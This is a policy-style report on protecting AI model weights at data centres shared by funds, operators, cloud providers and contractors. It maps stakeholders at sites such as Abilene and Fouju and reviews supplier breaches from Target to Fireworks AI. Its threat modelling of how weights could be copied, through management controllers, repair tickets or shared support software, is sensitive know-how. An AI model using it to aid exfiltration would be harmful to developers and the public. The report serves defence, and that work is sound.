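# Securing model weights in data centres with many owners and operators

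## Model weights and the parties who share an AI data centre

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learned during training. Anyone with a copy can run the model. The companies that train the most capable models mostly keep their weights secret, but many train and run those models in data centres that belong to someone else. An investment fund may own the building, a second company may run its power and cooling, a third may own the servers and rent them out, and many smaller firms may send in builders, guards and repair technicians. Securing weights there means preventing any of these parties, and anyone who breaks in through them, from taking a copy.

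Guo and Tomlinson (2026) found in *AI Data Center Security Analysis* that AI data centres still lack established security standards, guidelines and best practices of their own. The paper is a first draft, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released for comment in July 2026 as SP 800-239. It covers the computing environment and leaves the building, power and cooling systems, staff and most of the supply chain to a separate effort.

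### What a thief gets

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions, and the weights are the numbers that go into those steps. Training starts with roughly random weights and adjusts them to improve the outputs. By the end, nearly everything the model can do depends on the weights.

The US research organisation RAND (2024), which also drew up a scale of five security levels for weights, explained why weights attract thieves. A developer needs huge amounts of computing power and training data to produce them, along with whatever improvements in method its researchers have found. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. A thief needs enough computing power to run the stolen model, and also its architecture, the plan of how the weights fit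 together. RAND considered the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, because many more employees need to know it and an engineer can memorise it. A thief might also infer it from the structure of the weights.

Running a model can take far fewer chips than frontier developers have in their clusters. Those clusters contain hundreds of thousands of AI chips, according to IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank study that drew on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security. A 2-terabyte model fits into the memory of eleven chips with 192 gigabytes each, although serving many users at once would take more chips.

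Theft also ends the developer's control over how the model is used. A developer that sells access over the internet can watch for misuse, refuse requests and close accounts. It can do none of this with a copy on somebody else's machine, and it cannot recall the copy. An incomplete copy is worth much less, because each layer of the network works on the output of the layer before it, so a model with large gaps will usually produce nonsense.

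### How large the weights are, and how many copies exist

The size of a model's weights is the number of parameters multiplied by the space each one takes. Consider an invented data centre, the example site, which eight parties share and which holds a model with one trillion parameters. At 16 bits, or 2 bytes, per parameter:

1,000,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 2 terabytes

Guo and Tomlinson note that AI data centres increasingly use 8-bit formats, which would halve the size of the weights from 2 terabytes to 1. A thief who accepted some loss of quality could round the weights to 4 bits each and copy only half a terabyte.

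Nobody could memorise the weights of a model with a trillion parameters. Reading them out at one per second would take almost 32,000 years. IAPS calls weights uniquely defensible because, unlike an idea or an algorithm, they cannot pass from one person to another in conversation, and they are hard to move out unseen. RAND made a similar point about monitoring. But 2 terabytes fits on a portable drive from any electronics shop, and Guo and Tomlinson warn that data can leave an AI data centre fast. The size of the weights therefore protects them against memorisation, conversation and slow hidden channels, but does little to stop somebody who can plug a drive into the right machine or who controls a fast link to the outside.

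Training also produces extra copies of the weights that need guarding. Large training runs last weeks or months, and Guo and Tomlinson write that hardware at this scale fails daily and sometimes hourly. Developers therefore save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at a given moment, so that work can resume after a failure. A checkpoint often takes more space than the finished weights because it also includes data used by the training process. The widely used Adam method, for instance, keeps two extra numbers for every parameter. At 32 bits each, these would add 8 terabytes to the 2 terabytes of weights at the example site. A thief can copy the weights without the extra numbers, and a checkpoint from late in training may be nearly as good as the final model.

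Once the model is in service, every group of chips that answers requests needs the weights in its own memory. So at any moment there may be copies in shared storage, on local disks, in chip memory and in transit over the networks between them. Some developers now spread one training run over several data centres, so weights also travel over long-distance cables.

### Who is in the building

The *developer* trained the model and owns its weights. At a shared site, the developer is usually a customer and may have no independent access to the building.

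The *owners* are the funds, companies or states that hold equity in the site, its buildings or its chips. Equity alone does not let anyone log in to a server, but it may come with board seats, a say over which contractors are hired, and a right to inspect. Ownership can run through several layers of companies.

The *operator* is the company that runs the building, its power, its cooling and its physical security, and its staff can physically reach the machines. The *cloud provider* runs the servers and rents computing to the developer, and is sometimes the operator as well. The cloud provider's administrators often have closer access to the weights than anyone else outside the developer, because they control the layers beneath the developer's software. Each server has a small extra processor, the baseboard management controller, through which an administrator can restart the machine, change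 its start-up settings and replace its firmware. The controller is connected to a separate management network and works independently of the server's operating system. An intruder who takes it over has control at a lower level than most of the protections that a developer can install.

*Contractors* do construction, maintenance, repair, guarding and support. Some come once, and others are on site every day for years.

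The *host government* is the government of the state where the site is located. It can pass laws that compel the companies there to cooperate, and it can send officials into the site. IAPS expects energy shortages and slow permitting to push many new data centres outside the West, where it considers them especially vulnerable.

An insider is anyone in these groups who has authorised access and could misuse it, whoever employs them. Guo and Tomlinson count employees, contractors and administrators as insiders, as well as AI agents that act on their own inside the system.

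### The three-way trust dilemma

Guo and Tomlinson describe a "trust dilemma" among tenants, model owners and data centre operators, citing a white paper by the chipmaker Nvidia. Tenants, the customers who run applications on the shared machines, need their data to stay private. Model owners need to protect their weights and algorithms. Operators, a word that in the draft also covers cloud providers, need to protect the data centre from malicious code and from attacks by tenants. Taken pair by pair, the fears are roughly these:

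| | From tenants | From the model owner | From the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tenants fear** | Another tenant reading data left behind in a shared chip's memory | Someone reading or keeping their prompts and documents | Staff copying their data from disks or memory |
| **The model owner fears** | A tenant breaking out of its own workspace and reaching the weights | | Administrators or technicians copying the weights or tampering with them |
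| **The operator fears** | Malicious code, or workloads that strain power and cooling on purpose | Software that it cannot inspect, running across much of the site | |

Measures that protect one party can expose another. An operator has reason to inspect workloads for malicious code, but tenants and model owners would prefer that it saw nothing. Guo and Tomlinson recommend closely monitoring how users access data and models. They also recommend confidential computing, which uses hardware to hide data from the operator during processing. They do not settle who should give way when the two conflict.

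At a site that hosts a frontier model, the roles overlap further, because the developer is both a tenant of the cloud provider and a model owner with customers of its own. The three-sided dilemma also omits parties involved in most shared sites: the investors, the repair firm and the host government, each of which may have a way to access the machines.

### Why split ownership is a problem of its own

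A company that owns its building, employs its guards and runs its own servers may still have bad security, but somebody there has the authority to fix it. At a shared site, nobody may have that authority. This can cause difficulty even during an ordinary repair.

Suppose a server at the example site fails one night. The cloud provider opens a ticket and calls a repair contractor, the contractor sends a technician, and the operator's guard lets her in. She connects a laptop to the management network, replaces a part and leaves with the old one. The operator has the badge record for the door, the cloud provider has the ticket and the record of the management session, the contractor knows what happened to the old part, and the developer has a log of which accounts read its storage. If the developer later suspects that someone took a copy of the weights that night, it must ask the other three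 companies for their evidence, which they can refuse to provide unless a contract or a court obliges them.

Control over staff, networks and incident response is also divided among the companies that share the site. The developer can vet its own engineers, but it did not hire the guards and cannot dismiss the technicians. The building controls, the management network and the network that carries the model's traffic may each belong to a different company, and in that case no single security team can monitor them all. During a suspected theft, someone has to decide whether to cut the site's external connections, and the company able to cut them may lose revenue by doing so.

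Incentives make this worse. IAPS argues that private firms underinvest in security because they do not bear all the harm from a breach, some of which falls on national security and on competitors. Sharing a site shifts more of the harm onto others. If a maintenance firm's employee steals the weights, the firm may lose a contract, while the developer loses the model. IAPS lists weaknesses where "defensive responsibility is spread across multiple vendors and providers" among the areas most in need of work. RAND, by contrast, wrote its recommendations for AI organisations to carry out themselves. A developer that rents its computing cannot carry out all of them, so it has to obtain some through contracts and then check whether the other party has complied.

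Dividing control of a data centre among several parties can also improve security. If one party can reach the disks and only another holds the keys to decrypt them, a thief needs help from both. A large cloud provider may also have a better security team than a young AI company could hire. But these benefits depend on someone having designed the division to guard against theft, and data centres usually have many owners because of finance, land and electricity.

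### The public record on theft

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Distillation produces an imitation of a model without taking its weights. The copier sends the model a great many questions and trains another model on the answers. US officials accused Chinese companies of doing this in a statement covered by Rozen and Vicens (2026), in *US accuses Chinese AI firms of 'malicious' copying of AI technology*. Because the copier never needs the weights, securing the files in a data centre does not stop distillation.

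Leaks are harder to distinguish from theft. In 2024, RAND counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, or two by a looser count. The two candidates were a Meta model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024. Before the leaks, Meta had shared its model with outside researchers, and Mistral had shared its model with early customers.

The clearest change to the record since then came in autumn 2026 at Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for other businesses. On October 6, the company found an intruder misusing its internal credentials. According to David's *Fireworks AI Breach* (2026), its first bulletin reported no evidence that anyone had accessed customers' models. On November 9, after an outside investigation, the company told customers that the intruder had accessed secrets, datasets and incomplete model weights for a limited set of accounts. A second intrusion,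 on October 24, came through an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks's development machines. It exposed tens of thousands of files, some with customer data, according to a person quoted in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026).

Bengio and colleagues' finding still appears to hold, as of early December 2026, for the complete weights of a frontier model, but it has become less certain for weights of any kind. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that the intruders stole AI-related data, but the public accounts do not establish that they took a model they could run. Fireworks sells access to open models, so its customers' weights there were probably adapted versions of models that anyone can download. The company linked the October 6 intrusion to a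 criminal group that profits by selling stolen access to models, which suggests that weights were not the main target.

Insiders may also target secrets other than model weights. In October 2026, federal prosecutors charged a former OpenAI engineer with hiding a recorder behind a television in an executive conference room to capture talk about the company's technology (Law360, *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*). The charge is still an allegation. A recorder can capture ideas or plans that people discuss, but it can't copy 2 terabytes of weights.

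The short list of known cases is only limited evidence that thefts are rare, because some thefts would probably not become public. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so the victim may never notice. A state that had stolen a model would have good reason to keep the theft secret. Victims may also keep quiet. When IAPS wrote, most AI companies had no duty to report incidents. OpenAI did not notify the authorities of a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker had acted alone, with no link to a foreign government.

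## Mapping who owns, runs and can reach the site

The first task at a shared site is to list everyone who could reach the weights and everyone who could give those people instructions. Announcements of new data centres are a poor starting point because they mostly name the funding partners and seldom mention contractors such as the firm that replaces failed network cards.

Contracts are a good starting point for the map. The developer's contract names the cloud provider, the cloud provider's lease names the landlord, and the landlord's own contracts name the operator, the builder and the lenders. Whoever draws up the map should follow the contracts down to every firm that sends people to the site or connects to it remotely, and trace ownership up to a person, a state or a listed company with no controlling shareholder. They should then compare the result with the site's badge records and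 the user accounts on each network. Any name that appears in those records but in no contract probably belongs to a subcontractor.

For each party, the map records five things:

1. Economic stake: shares, loans, rent, fees, guarantees and options to buy shares.
2. Governance rights: board seats, vetoes, inspection rights and any say over who runs the site.
3. Physical access: which rooms, at what hours, and whether with an escort.
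4. System access: which networks and accounts, including the management network, the building controls and any remote support connection.
5. Governments that can compel it: the host government, and those of the countries where the party and its parent companies are based.

Every entry, including "none", needs a date and evidence, such as a contract clause or an account list. The last step is to identify whom each party without access of its own can appoint, dismiss or pay.

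### Abilene, Texas

The data centre at Abilene, built for OpenAI's use, has at least six layers of companies. Crusoe (2025), the site's developer, announced a $15 billion joint venture to put up eight buildings with the investment firm Primary Digital Infrastructure and funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, an asset manager. Loans cover most of the cost. According to CommercialSearch, JPMorgan lent $2.3 billion for the first two buildings (*Blue Owl JV Obtains $2.3B for Data Center Project*) and led a group that lent $7.1 billion for the other six (*Blue Owl JV Lands $7.1B for Data Center Project*). Oracle, the cloud provider, agreed to lease the site for 15 years. It also planned to spend about $40 billion on some 400,000 Nvidia chips and lease the computing power to OpenAI, according to a Financial Times report quoted in Siegler's *The Stargate Data Center Layer Cake*.

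Most of these stakes are purely financial, so Blue Owl, Primary Digital Infrastructure and the banks have no routine reason to send anyone into a server hall. Crusoe holds equity too, but it also designed the first two buildings and operates them. Oracle leases the buildings and owns the chips, so it probably has the close access to the weights that cloud providers usually have. OpenAI has the most to lose from a theft, but it owns neither the buildings nor the chips.

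The map should include parties that are easy to miss, such as the energy company Lancium. One of the investors quoted in Crusoe's announcement places the data centre on the "Lancium Clean Campus". The map should also include the building firms. About 3,000 people were working on the site each day in May 2025, and Crusoe expected nearly 5,000. Fortune's *OpenAI, Oracle, and SoftBank expand Stargate with five new AI data centers* (2025) reports that police escorted journalists to the half-finished complex in September 2025, where the journalists walked through halls holding tens of thousands of Nvidia chips. With chips in place during construction, it matters a great deal whether a builder's badge opens a finished hall.

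Foreign states also hold stakes one level above the joint venture, and a map that stopped at its three members would miss them. In September 2026, Crusoe raised $3.9 billion at a valuation of about $30.9 billion. Abu Dhabi's state fund Mubadala co-led the round and Qatar's sovereign fund took part, as ServerNews' *Crusoe, застройщик ЦОД OpenAI Stargate, привлекла $3,9 млрд* (2026) reported. The round's investors together bought at most about 13% of the company. A stake of that size gives no access to the Abilene site, though it might come with a board seat or a right to information.

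### Who controls a Stargate site

Abilene was the first site of Stargate, which OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investment group SoftBank announced in January 2025 as a $500 billion venture. The three then argued for months over who would control the data centres. OpenAI at first wanted to own them to avoid depending on cloud companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Stargate AI data centers for OpenAI reportedly delayed by squabbles between partners*. But lenders would not finance a company with heavy losses and an unproven business. More than a year after the announcement, the joint venture had no staff and was not developing any data centres, according to The Decoder's *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes*, which draws on reporting by The Information.

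OpenAI turned to separate deals with each partner. By April 2026 it was calling Stargate an "umbrella for our compute strategy", according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI has effectively abandoned first-party Stargate data centers*. The dispute therefore ended without an answer that applied to every site, and the division of control now varies by site. In New Mexico, as at Abilene, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*. In Milam County, Texas, SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy owns the site, while OpenAI leases it and controls the design.

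OpenAI's design control at the Milam site covers the cluster architecture, cooling, racks and power, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn't finance its data centers, so it took control of hardware*. This helps security because a cluster's layout largely determines which machines hold the weights and which networks lead to them. But it doesn't let OpenAI decide who can enter the building once it opens. Accounts also differ on who will run the site. The Decoder describes SB Energy as its developer and owner, while Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI will both design and operate it. Both could be right if one company runs the servers and another runs the building. Because "operate" is too vague, a map should show who controls the door system, the building controls and the management network.

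The largest of these sites is a former uranium plant in Pike County, Ohio. Deutscher (2026) reports in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* that, under an August 2026 agreement, SB Energy will own and operate the campus and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model* also lists Nvidia as the exclusive supplier of the computing platform, the US Department of Energy as involved in part of the land arrangements, and AEP Ohio as the grid company.

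Knowing who operates a site may not be enough to know who will be in the building. SB Energy had 223 employees when it filed to list its shares in September, according to Renaissance Capital's *SB Energy*. OpenAI (2026) expects the Ohio campus alone to create 2,500 long-term operating jobs. Unless SB Energy grows enormously, many of those people will work for other companies.

OpenAI has also invested $500 million in its landlord, SB Energy. It holds warrants, which are rights to acquire shares, but TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s SB Energy Warrants Are Valued at $5.5 Billion* puts its expected stake after the listing below 10%. Nvidia plans to buy $1.5 billion of non-voting shares, according to w.media's *SoftBank’s AI infrastructure firm SB Energy files to go public on Nasdaq* (2026). OpenAI's influence comes mainly from being the tenant. SB Energy's prospectus lists being "substantially dependent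 on OpenAI" among its risks, as SiliconANGLE reported. A developer in that position can ask for security terms that no small shareholder would get, and is best placed to do so before it signs the lease.

### What a majority stake brings

At Fouju, south-east of Paris, a foreign state fund holds most of the equity in a planned campus that French officials have promoted as "sovereign". Petitjean (2026), in *MGX, the shady Emirati fund behind France’s flagship “sovereign” data center project*, worked out the shares from the French company register: 70% for the Abu Dhabi fund MGX, 25% for the French public investment bank Bpifrance, 4% for Nvidia and 1% for the AI developer Mistral. An MGX executive runs the project company.

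The register established the shares, even though some documents were partly redacted. It could not show what the shares allow their holders to do, because the shareholders' agreement is confidential. At public meetings, the developers called the financing and the French state's means of control trade secrets. Seventy per cent of the shares would normally carry any simple-majority vote, but an agreement can give a holder of 25%, or even 1%, a veto over the choice of operator or the sale of the site. An outsider therefore cannot fill in most of the map's second column, but a tenant can insist on seeing the relevant clauses before it moves in.

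Petitjean's article is openly hostile to the project, and MGX, Mistral and Bpifrance did not answer his questions, but two of the links he found would belong on any map of the site. The fund Mubadala, which now holds shares in Crusoe, founded MGX with the Emirati AI company G42. Mubadala and Bpifrance also bought a stake in the consulting firm Socotec in 2024, and Socotec is now a partner in the Fouju project. So the same investors may be involved both as owners and through a contractor, and one state may have interests in several sites that look unrelated when each is mapped separately.

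The European Union's planned AI gigafactories will raise similar questions. Consortia of companies are to build these computing centres, each with around 100,000 advanced chips, using public and private money. A public funder should have its own line, separate from the host government, because its grant may give it inspection or reporting rights.

Joint ventures like these have become common. Bayarte and Bhargava, in *Joint Ventures as the Operating System of AI Infrastructure*, a study published in 2026 by the consultancy Ankura, examined about 100 AI infrastructure partnerships announced from 2021 to 2025. The yearly count rose from 7 in 2023 to 56 in 2025. About half were joint ventures, and the authors sorted the 51 ventures by main purpose:

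| Main purpose of the joint venture | Share of the 51 |
|---|---|
| Building or expanding data centres and computing clusters | 52% |
| Combining energy supply with data centres | 20% |
| Bringing in capital from funds, banks or states | 18% |
| Making chips and other hardware | 10% |

Bayarte and Bhargava describe a typical arrangement in which a capital provider holds the majority stake and an operating company with a minority stake runs the project. They cite Blue Owl's venture with Meta in Louisiana, where Blue Owl holds 80% and Meta 20%. At such a site, the operating company controls physical access even though the majority shareholder can outvote it.

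The study also found that ventures stall when important decisions need unanimous consent. Partners most often deadlock over which customers to accept, how to allocate capacity and when to put in more money. The study does not list security among the decision rights it recommends settling in advance, but security depends on several of them. Accepting a second customer may put another company's staff in the same halls. And if replacing a negligent operator takes every partner's consent, any one partner can keep it in place. The study covers a sample of announced deals and comes from a firm that advises on joint ventures, so its percentages are rough. The split between voting rights and daily control also fits Abilene, where funds put up capital and Crusoe operates the buildings.

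### How loans and sales change the map

A lender normally has no access to a site as long as the borrower pays. If the borrower defaults, project finance contracts commonly give lenders step-in rights, which let them take over the borrower's place in its contracts, appoint another operator or sell the shares. Bayarte and Bhargava also recommend step-in rights for when the partner responsible for power misses its deadlines. In either case, a party listed as having no access could soon be choosing who runs the building. The lenders can also change through refinancing, or when banks sell parts of a loan to funds the developer does not know.

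Some contracts already provide for a sale. If OpenAI gave up its Ohio lease and no other tenant came forward, Nvidia would reportedly cover up to $105 billion of the loss when SB Energy sold the site. The guarantee covers 4.25 gigawatts of the campus. Nvidia may extend it to another 3.78 gigawatts, and if it declines, OpenAI has to find a different guarantor. The guarantee makes the project easier to finance and doesn't give Nvidia physical access to the site. But if the lease failed, Nvidia would have a strong interest in who bought the site because it would be covering the shortfall.

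A sale can also change the owner of many sites at once. In October 2025, a group including MGX and BlackRock's Global Infrastructure Partners agreed to buy Aligned Data Centers, which has dozens of campuses in the Americas, in a deal that valued the company at about $40 billion. After such a purchase, the same guards and technicians may stay, but the new owner can replace their managers. Governments can examine some of these purchases under investment review laws.

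The map should also include former owners and managers until someone has confirmed that their access is gone. A company that buys a data centre firm takes on its accounts, equipment and remote connections, which people who have left may still be able to use. In 2026, for example, SoftBank acquired the US entity of SkyVault AI, a data centre company led in part by a former executive of Megaspeed, according to The Information's *How SoftBank Quietly Flipped a Megaspeed-Linked Data Center Firm*. US authorities are investigating Megaspeed over the smuggling of Nvidia chips into China, but the investigation does not show that SkyVault did anything wrong.

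A sensible rule is to redraw the map before any share sale, new loan or change of tenant, operator or contractor takes effect, and at least every few months. Tenants can change even before a site opens. According to Siegler, Elon Musk's company xAI withdrew from the Abilene site and Microsoft declined to take on the lease before the computing went to OpenAI.

### The map of the example site

The example site belongs to a joint venture with three members: an infrastructure fund with 40%, a foreign state fund with 35% and a builder with 25%. The venture has no staff, so the map lists its members instead. The venture also has no loans yet. The map also lists an operator, a cloud provider, the developer, a repair firm and a guarding firm, for a total of eight parties.

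| Party | Economic stake | Governance rights | Physical access | System access | Governments that can compel it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure fund | 40% of the venture | Votes its shares; veto over new loans | Escorted visits | None | Host; its home state |
| State fund | 35% of the venture | Votes its shares; veto over new loans; quarterly inspection | Escorted visits | None | The state that owns it; host |
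| Builder | 25% of the venture; construction fees | Votes its shares | Daily, in unfinished halls and plant rooms | Building controls during installation | Host |
| Operator | Yearly fee | Can shut off power in an emergency | All areas, at all hours | Building controls; door and camera systems | Host |
| Cloud provider | Owns the servers; pays rent | Approves changes to the halls | Server halls | Management network, servers and storage | Host; its home state |
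| Developer | Owns the weights; pays for computing | Yearly audit, by contract | Escorted visits | Its own software and storage accounts | Its home state; host |
| Repair firm | Fee per job | None | Server halls, with a repair ticket | Management network during repairs | Host; its parent's home state |
| Guarding firm | Monthly fee | None | All doors | Badge and camera systems | Host |

If the developer had time to examine only one of these companies this month, the repair firm would be a better choice than the state fund. The repair firm's technicians can connect a laptop to the management network even though the firm holds no equity, while the two funds that hold 75% of the equity cannot log in to anything.

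The state fund could gain access to the weights by using its votes to choose the operator. Appointing the operator takes a simple majority of the shares, so any two members can outvote the third, and the builder's 25% counts for as much in that decision as the infrastructure fund's 40%. If the state fund bought out the builder, its share would rise from 35% to 60%, and it could appoint a new operator alone. The sale itself would not change anyone's badge or password, but a year later a company chosen by a foreign state could be running the doors and cameras.

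### How the risk adds up

More parties mean more chances of a leak. Suppose that each of the eight had a 2% chance per year of leaking some of the weights, whether through a dishonest employee or through an intruder who got in by way of that company. The 2% is invented, because nobody has enough recorded thefts to estimate the true figure. If the eight chances were independent, the chance that none of them leaked in a year would be 0.98 multiplied by itself eight times, and the chance of at least one leak would be:

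1 − 0.98⁸ ≈ 0.15, or about 15%

Over five years it would be 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%.

In practice, the risk would differ between parties. Using the map, someone might estimate it at 0.1% for each of the two funds and 8% for the repair firm, leaving the other five at 2% each. The total risk is then about 17%. Halving the repair firm's risk lowers the total to about 13%, while halving the risk from both funds lowers it by about a tenth of a percentage point.

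Leaks at different parties are not independent when the parties share something. The operator, the cloud provider and the repair firm may all use the same remote support software, or two of them may hire technicians from the same agency. One break-in could then expose several companies at once. If each of eight parties has a 2% chance of leaking in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year could be anywhere from 2%, if all eight always leaked together, to 16%, if no two ever leaked in the same year. Shared weaknesses can therefore make the yearly chance of a leak look lower.

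Shared dependencies weaken any protection that relies on two parties failing separately. Suppose the cloud provider holds the encrypted weights and another company holds the keys. If each has an independent 2% chance of a break-in a year, the chance of both in the same year is 0.02 × 0.02, or 1 in 2,500. If both use the same support software, and every break-in comes through it and affects them both, the chance is 1 in 50. The map should therefore also record the software, staffing agencies and suppliers that the parties share.

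## What past breaches through suppliers and operators show

Hardly any thefts of model weights are publicly known, but many break-ins through a contractor, an operator or a cloud company are, and investigators or prosecutors have described several in detail. The intruders mostly wanted card numbers, emails and trade secrets, but they exploited kinds of access that also exist at a shared AI data centre, such as a contractor's login or a provider's secret key.

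### A refrigeration contractor's login

In 2013, the US retailer Target let a refrigeration firm, Fazio Mechanical Services, connect to its network to send bills, submit contracts and manage projects. Criminals stole the firm's login, apparently with emails carrying malware. They entered Target's network on November 12, reached the tills and took the details of about 40 million payment cards, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014). The committee's staff worked from press reports and expert analyses, and could not establish how the intruders got from a billing system to the tills. The staff concluded that Target had apparently failed to isolate its most sensitive systems from the rest of the network.

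Target's detection software reportedly raised urgent alerts as the intruders installed their tools, but the security team did not act on them. The company learned of the theft on December 12, when the Justice Department contacted it. The intruders lost their access three days later, after about a month in the network.

That September, an outside assessor had certified that Target met the card industry's security standard, but the certificate covered only the part of the network that handled payment cards. The standard required a second login step, such as a code sent to a phone, for remote access to that part. The billing system was outside it, and a former manager said Target rarely asked small contractors for the extra step.

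Target bore most of the consequences of its contractor's weak security. Its chief executive left in May 2014, and in 2017 the company agreed to pay $18.5 million to settle with 47 states.

### Firms that run other companies' systems

Fazio's login was meant only for paperwork. Managed service providers, which run other companies' computers remotely, need far more access, and a single administrator may be able to enter many clients' systems. (Remote support by engineers abroad raises a similar concern.) In 2014, a Chinese group known as APT10 began breaking into such providers and using their networks to attack clients, according to Unit 42, the research and investigations arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The campaign became known as Cloud Hopper.

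Security Affairs' *US DoJ indicts Chinese hackers over state-sponsored cyber espionage* recounts that experts from the consultancy PwC and the defence company BAE Systems exposed the campaign in April 2017. It had been running for about three years. In December 2018, the U.S. Department of Justice announced charges against two men, Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong, whom it accused of working with a regional bureau of China's Ministry of State Security. The indictment covers intrusions from 2006 to 2018, and the alleged victims include at least 45 technology companies as well as the service providers.

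The charges remain allegations because no court has tried the two men. CRN's *U.S. Justice Department Indicts Chinese Hackers For Targeting MSPs* reported that the deputy attorney general could only express hope that they would one day face a courtroom. A client that lost its secrets through a service provider could expect little from the criminal case.

A supplier can also let intruders in without having any account on the customer's network. The software company SolarWinds sold Orion, which organisations used to monitor their networks. Intruders broke into SolarWinds and hid malicious code in updates to Orion, which customers began installing in spring 2020. About 18,000 customers received the code. The intruders, whom the US government identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, then broke into about 100 companies and nine federal agencies.

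The attackers had been inside SolarWinds for more than a year when the tampering with its software was discovered in December 2020. FireEye, a security firm and SolarWinds customer, found it while investigating a theft of its own tools. SolarWinds later paid $26 million to settle with shareholders. The US Securities and Exchange Commission sued the company and its head of security in 2023, but a judge dismissed most of the case and the agency dropped the rest in November 2025.

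An access map based only on badge records and user accounts would miss a monitoring software supplier like SolarWinds. Monitoring software often has wide access because it has to watch everything, so the map should also include anyone who can change that software.

### The data centre's customer portal

In one case, hackers obtained emails and passwords for the customer-support websites of two large Asian data centre operators, GDS of Shanghai and ST Telemedia Global Data Centres of Singapore. Bloomberg Law's *Hackers Scored Corporate Giants’ Logins for Data Centers* (2023) reports, citing the security firm Resecurity, that about 2,000 of their customers were affected. The evidence for this case comes from the security firm and the press, not an official inquiry.

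Resecurity said it had infiltrated the hacking group. It found that the hackers had logged in to the accounts of at least five customers, including China's main foreign exchange and debt trading platform, according to a Bloomberg article reprinted in The Columbian. It is unknown whether or how the hackers used the other logins. The attacks came to light in 2021 and continued as recently as January 2023, according to SC Media's *Two data centers used by major tech firms hacked*.

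GDS confirmed a 2021 breach of a support website (Cybersecurity Help, *Hackers compromised Asia-based data centers*). ST Telemedia said it had noticed no data loss and no effect on its customer portals (Dissent, 2023, *Singapore data centre says no data loss discovered*). Neither company is known to have faced a penalty.

Customers of data centres commonly log in to support websites to book visits, send equipment and ask staff to work on their machines. At the example site, the repair technician gets past the guard because the cloud provider has opened a ticket. Anyone who can open a convincing ticket may be able to send a person into the server hall, so the ticket system belongs in the map's system access column, along with the names of those who can approve a request.

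### A cloud provider's signing key

Investigators have published far more about the theft of emails from Microsoft's Exchange Online service in 2023. When someone logs in to such a service, the provider issues a token, a kind of digital pass, and signs it with a secret key. The mail system checks the signature before letting the holder in, so anyone who has the key can make tokens for other people's accounts. A Chinese espionage group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 had obtained one of these keys. The *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a former US panel of officials and private experts, describes how the group used the key to enter the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people.

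Microsoft created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts and meant to retire it in March 2021. But the company still replaced such keys by hand, and it stopped doing so in 2021 after a major outage linked to the procedure. It had no automatic alert for keys that were too old. A separate flaw let the consumer key work for business accounts too, which gave the group access to essentially any mailbox on the service.

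The US State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. Its security team had written a rule, nicknamed Big Yellow Taxi, that raised an alarm when mailboxes were opened in an unusual way. The rule had produced false alarms before, but the analysts investigated this one and contacted Microsoft on June 16. Microsoft took another ten days to work out that someone was signing passes with Microsoft's own key. The intruders had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

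Microsoft still did not know how the group had obtained the key when the Board finished its review in March 2024. The company had drawn up 46 hypotheses. In September 2023 it published a post describing the one it considered most probable. It told the Board in November that the post was inaccurate, but did not correct it until the following March.

Microsoft suspects that this intrusion was linked to an earlier one in 2021, which began with an engineer at Affirmed Networks, a company Microsoft had bought in 2020. It believes that the group compromised the engineer's device before the purchase, and that the engineer then received a Microsoft corporate login. No direct evidence connects the two intrusions, but the 2021 intrusion is still a good reason to check an acquired company's equipment before connecting it to any system that could give access to the weights.

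The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It could recommend changes but had no power to impose a penalty.

### Breaches at AI companies' suppliers

Since late 2025, similar breaches have affected suppliers of AI companies. Mixpanel, which analysed web traffic for OpenAI, said it detected a campaign of fraudulent text messages on November 8, 2025 (Security Affairs, *OpenAI data may have been exposed after a cyberattack*). An attacker exported data about some users of OpenAI's developer platform. The breach involved no weights, and OpenAI reported that no chats, passwords or access keys had leaked. In December, OpenAI amended its notice, *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), to clarify that the breach had also affected a limited number of ChatGPT users. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel.

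A more serious case came in April 2026, when a small group gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had restricted to selected partners. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to Bloomberg's reporting in Fortune (2026). The group used that member's access and guessed the model's online location, helped by information about Anthropic's past practices that other hackers had taken from Mercor, a startup involved in AI training.

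According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, the group got in on launch day and still had access when Bloomberg published its report. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence that its core systems were affected. The reports describe people using the model, and none suggests that anyone copied its weights. But the group combined a leak from one supplier with access through another, so a map that rated Mercor and the contractor separately would have understated the risk.

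Of these cases, only the one at Fireworks AI involved weights, and those were incomplete. The damage also spread to the systems of Fireworks' customers. Uber had built a cloud environment for Fireworks to use. According to David, someone used Fireworks' valid credentials to read drivers' licence data in that environment on October 7, 2026, the day after Fireworks found the first intrusion, and Uber's alerts never fired.

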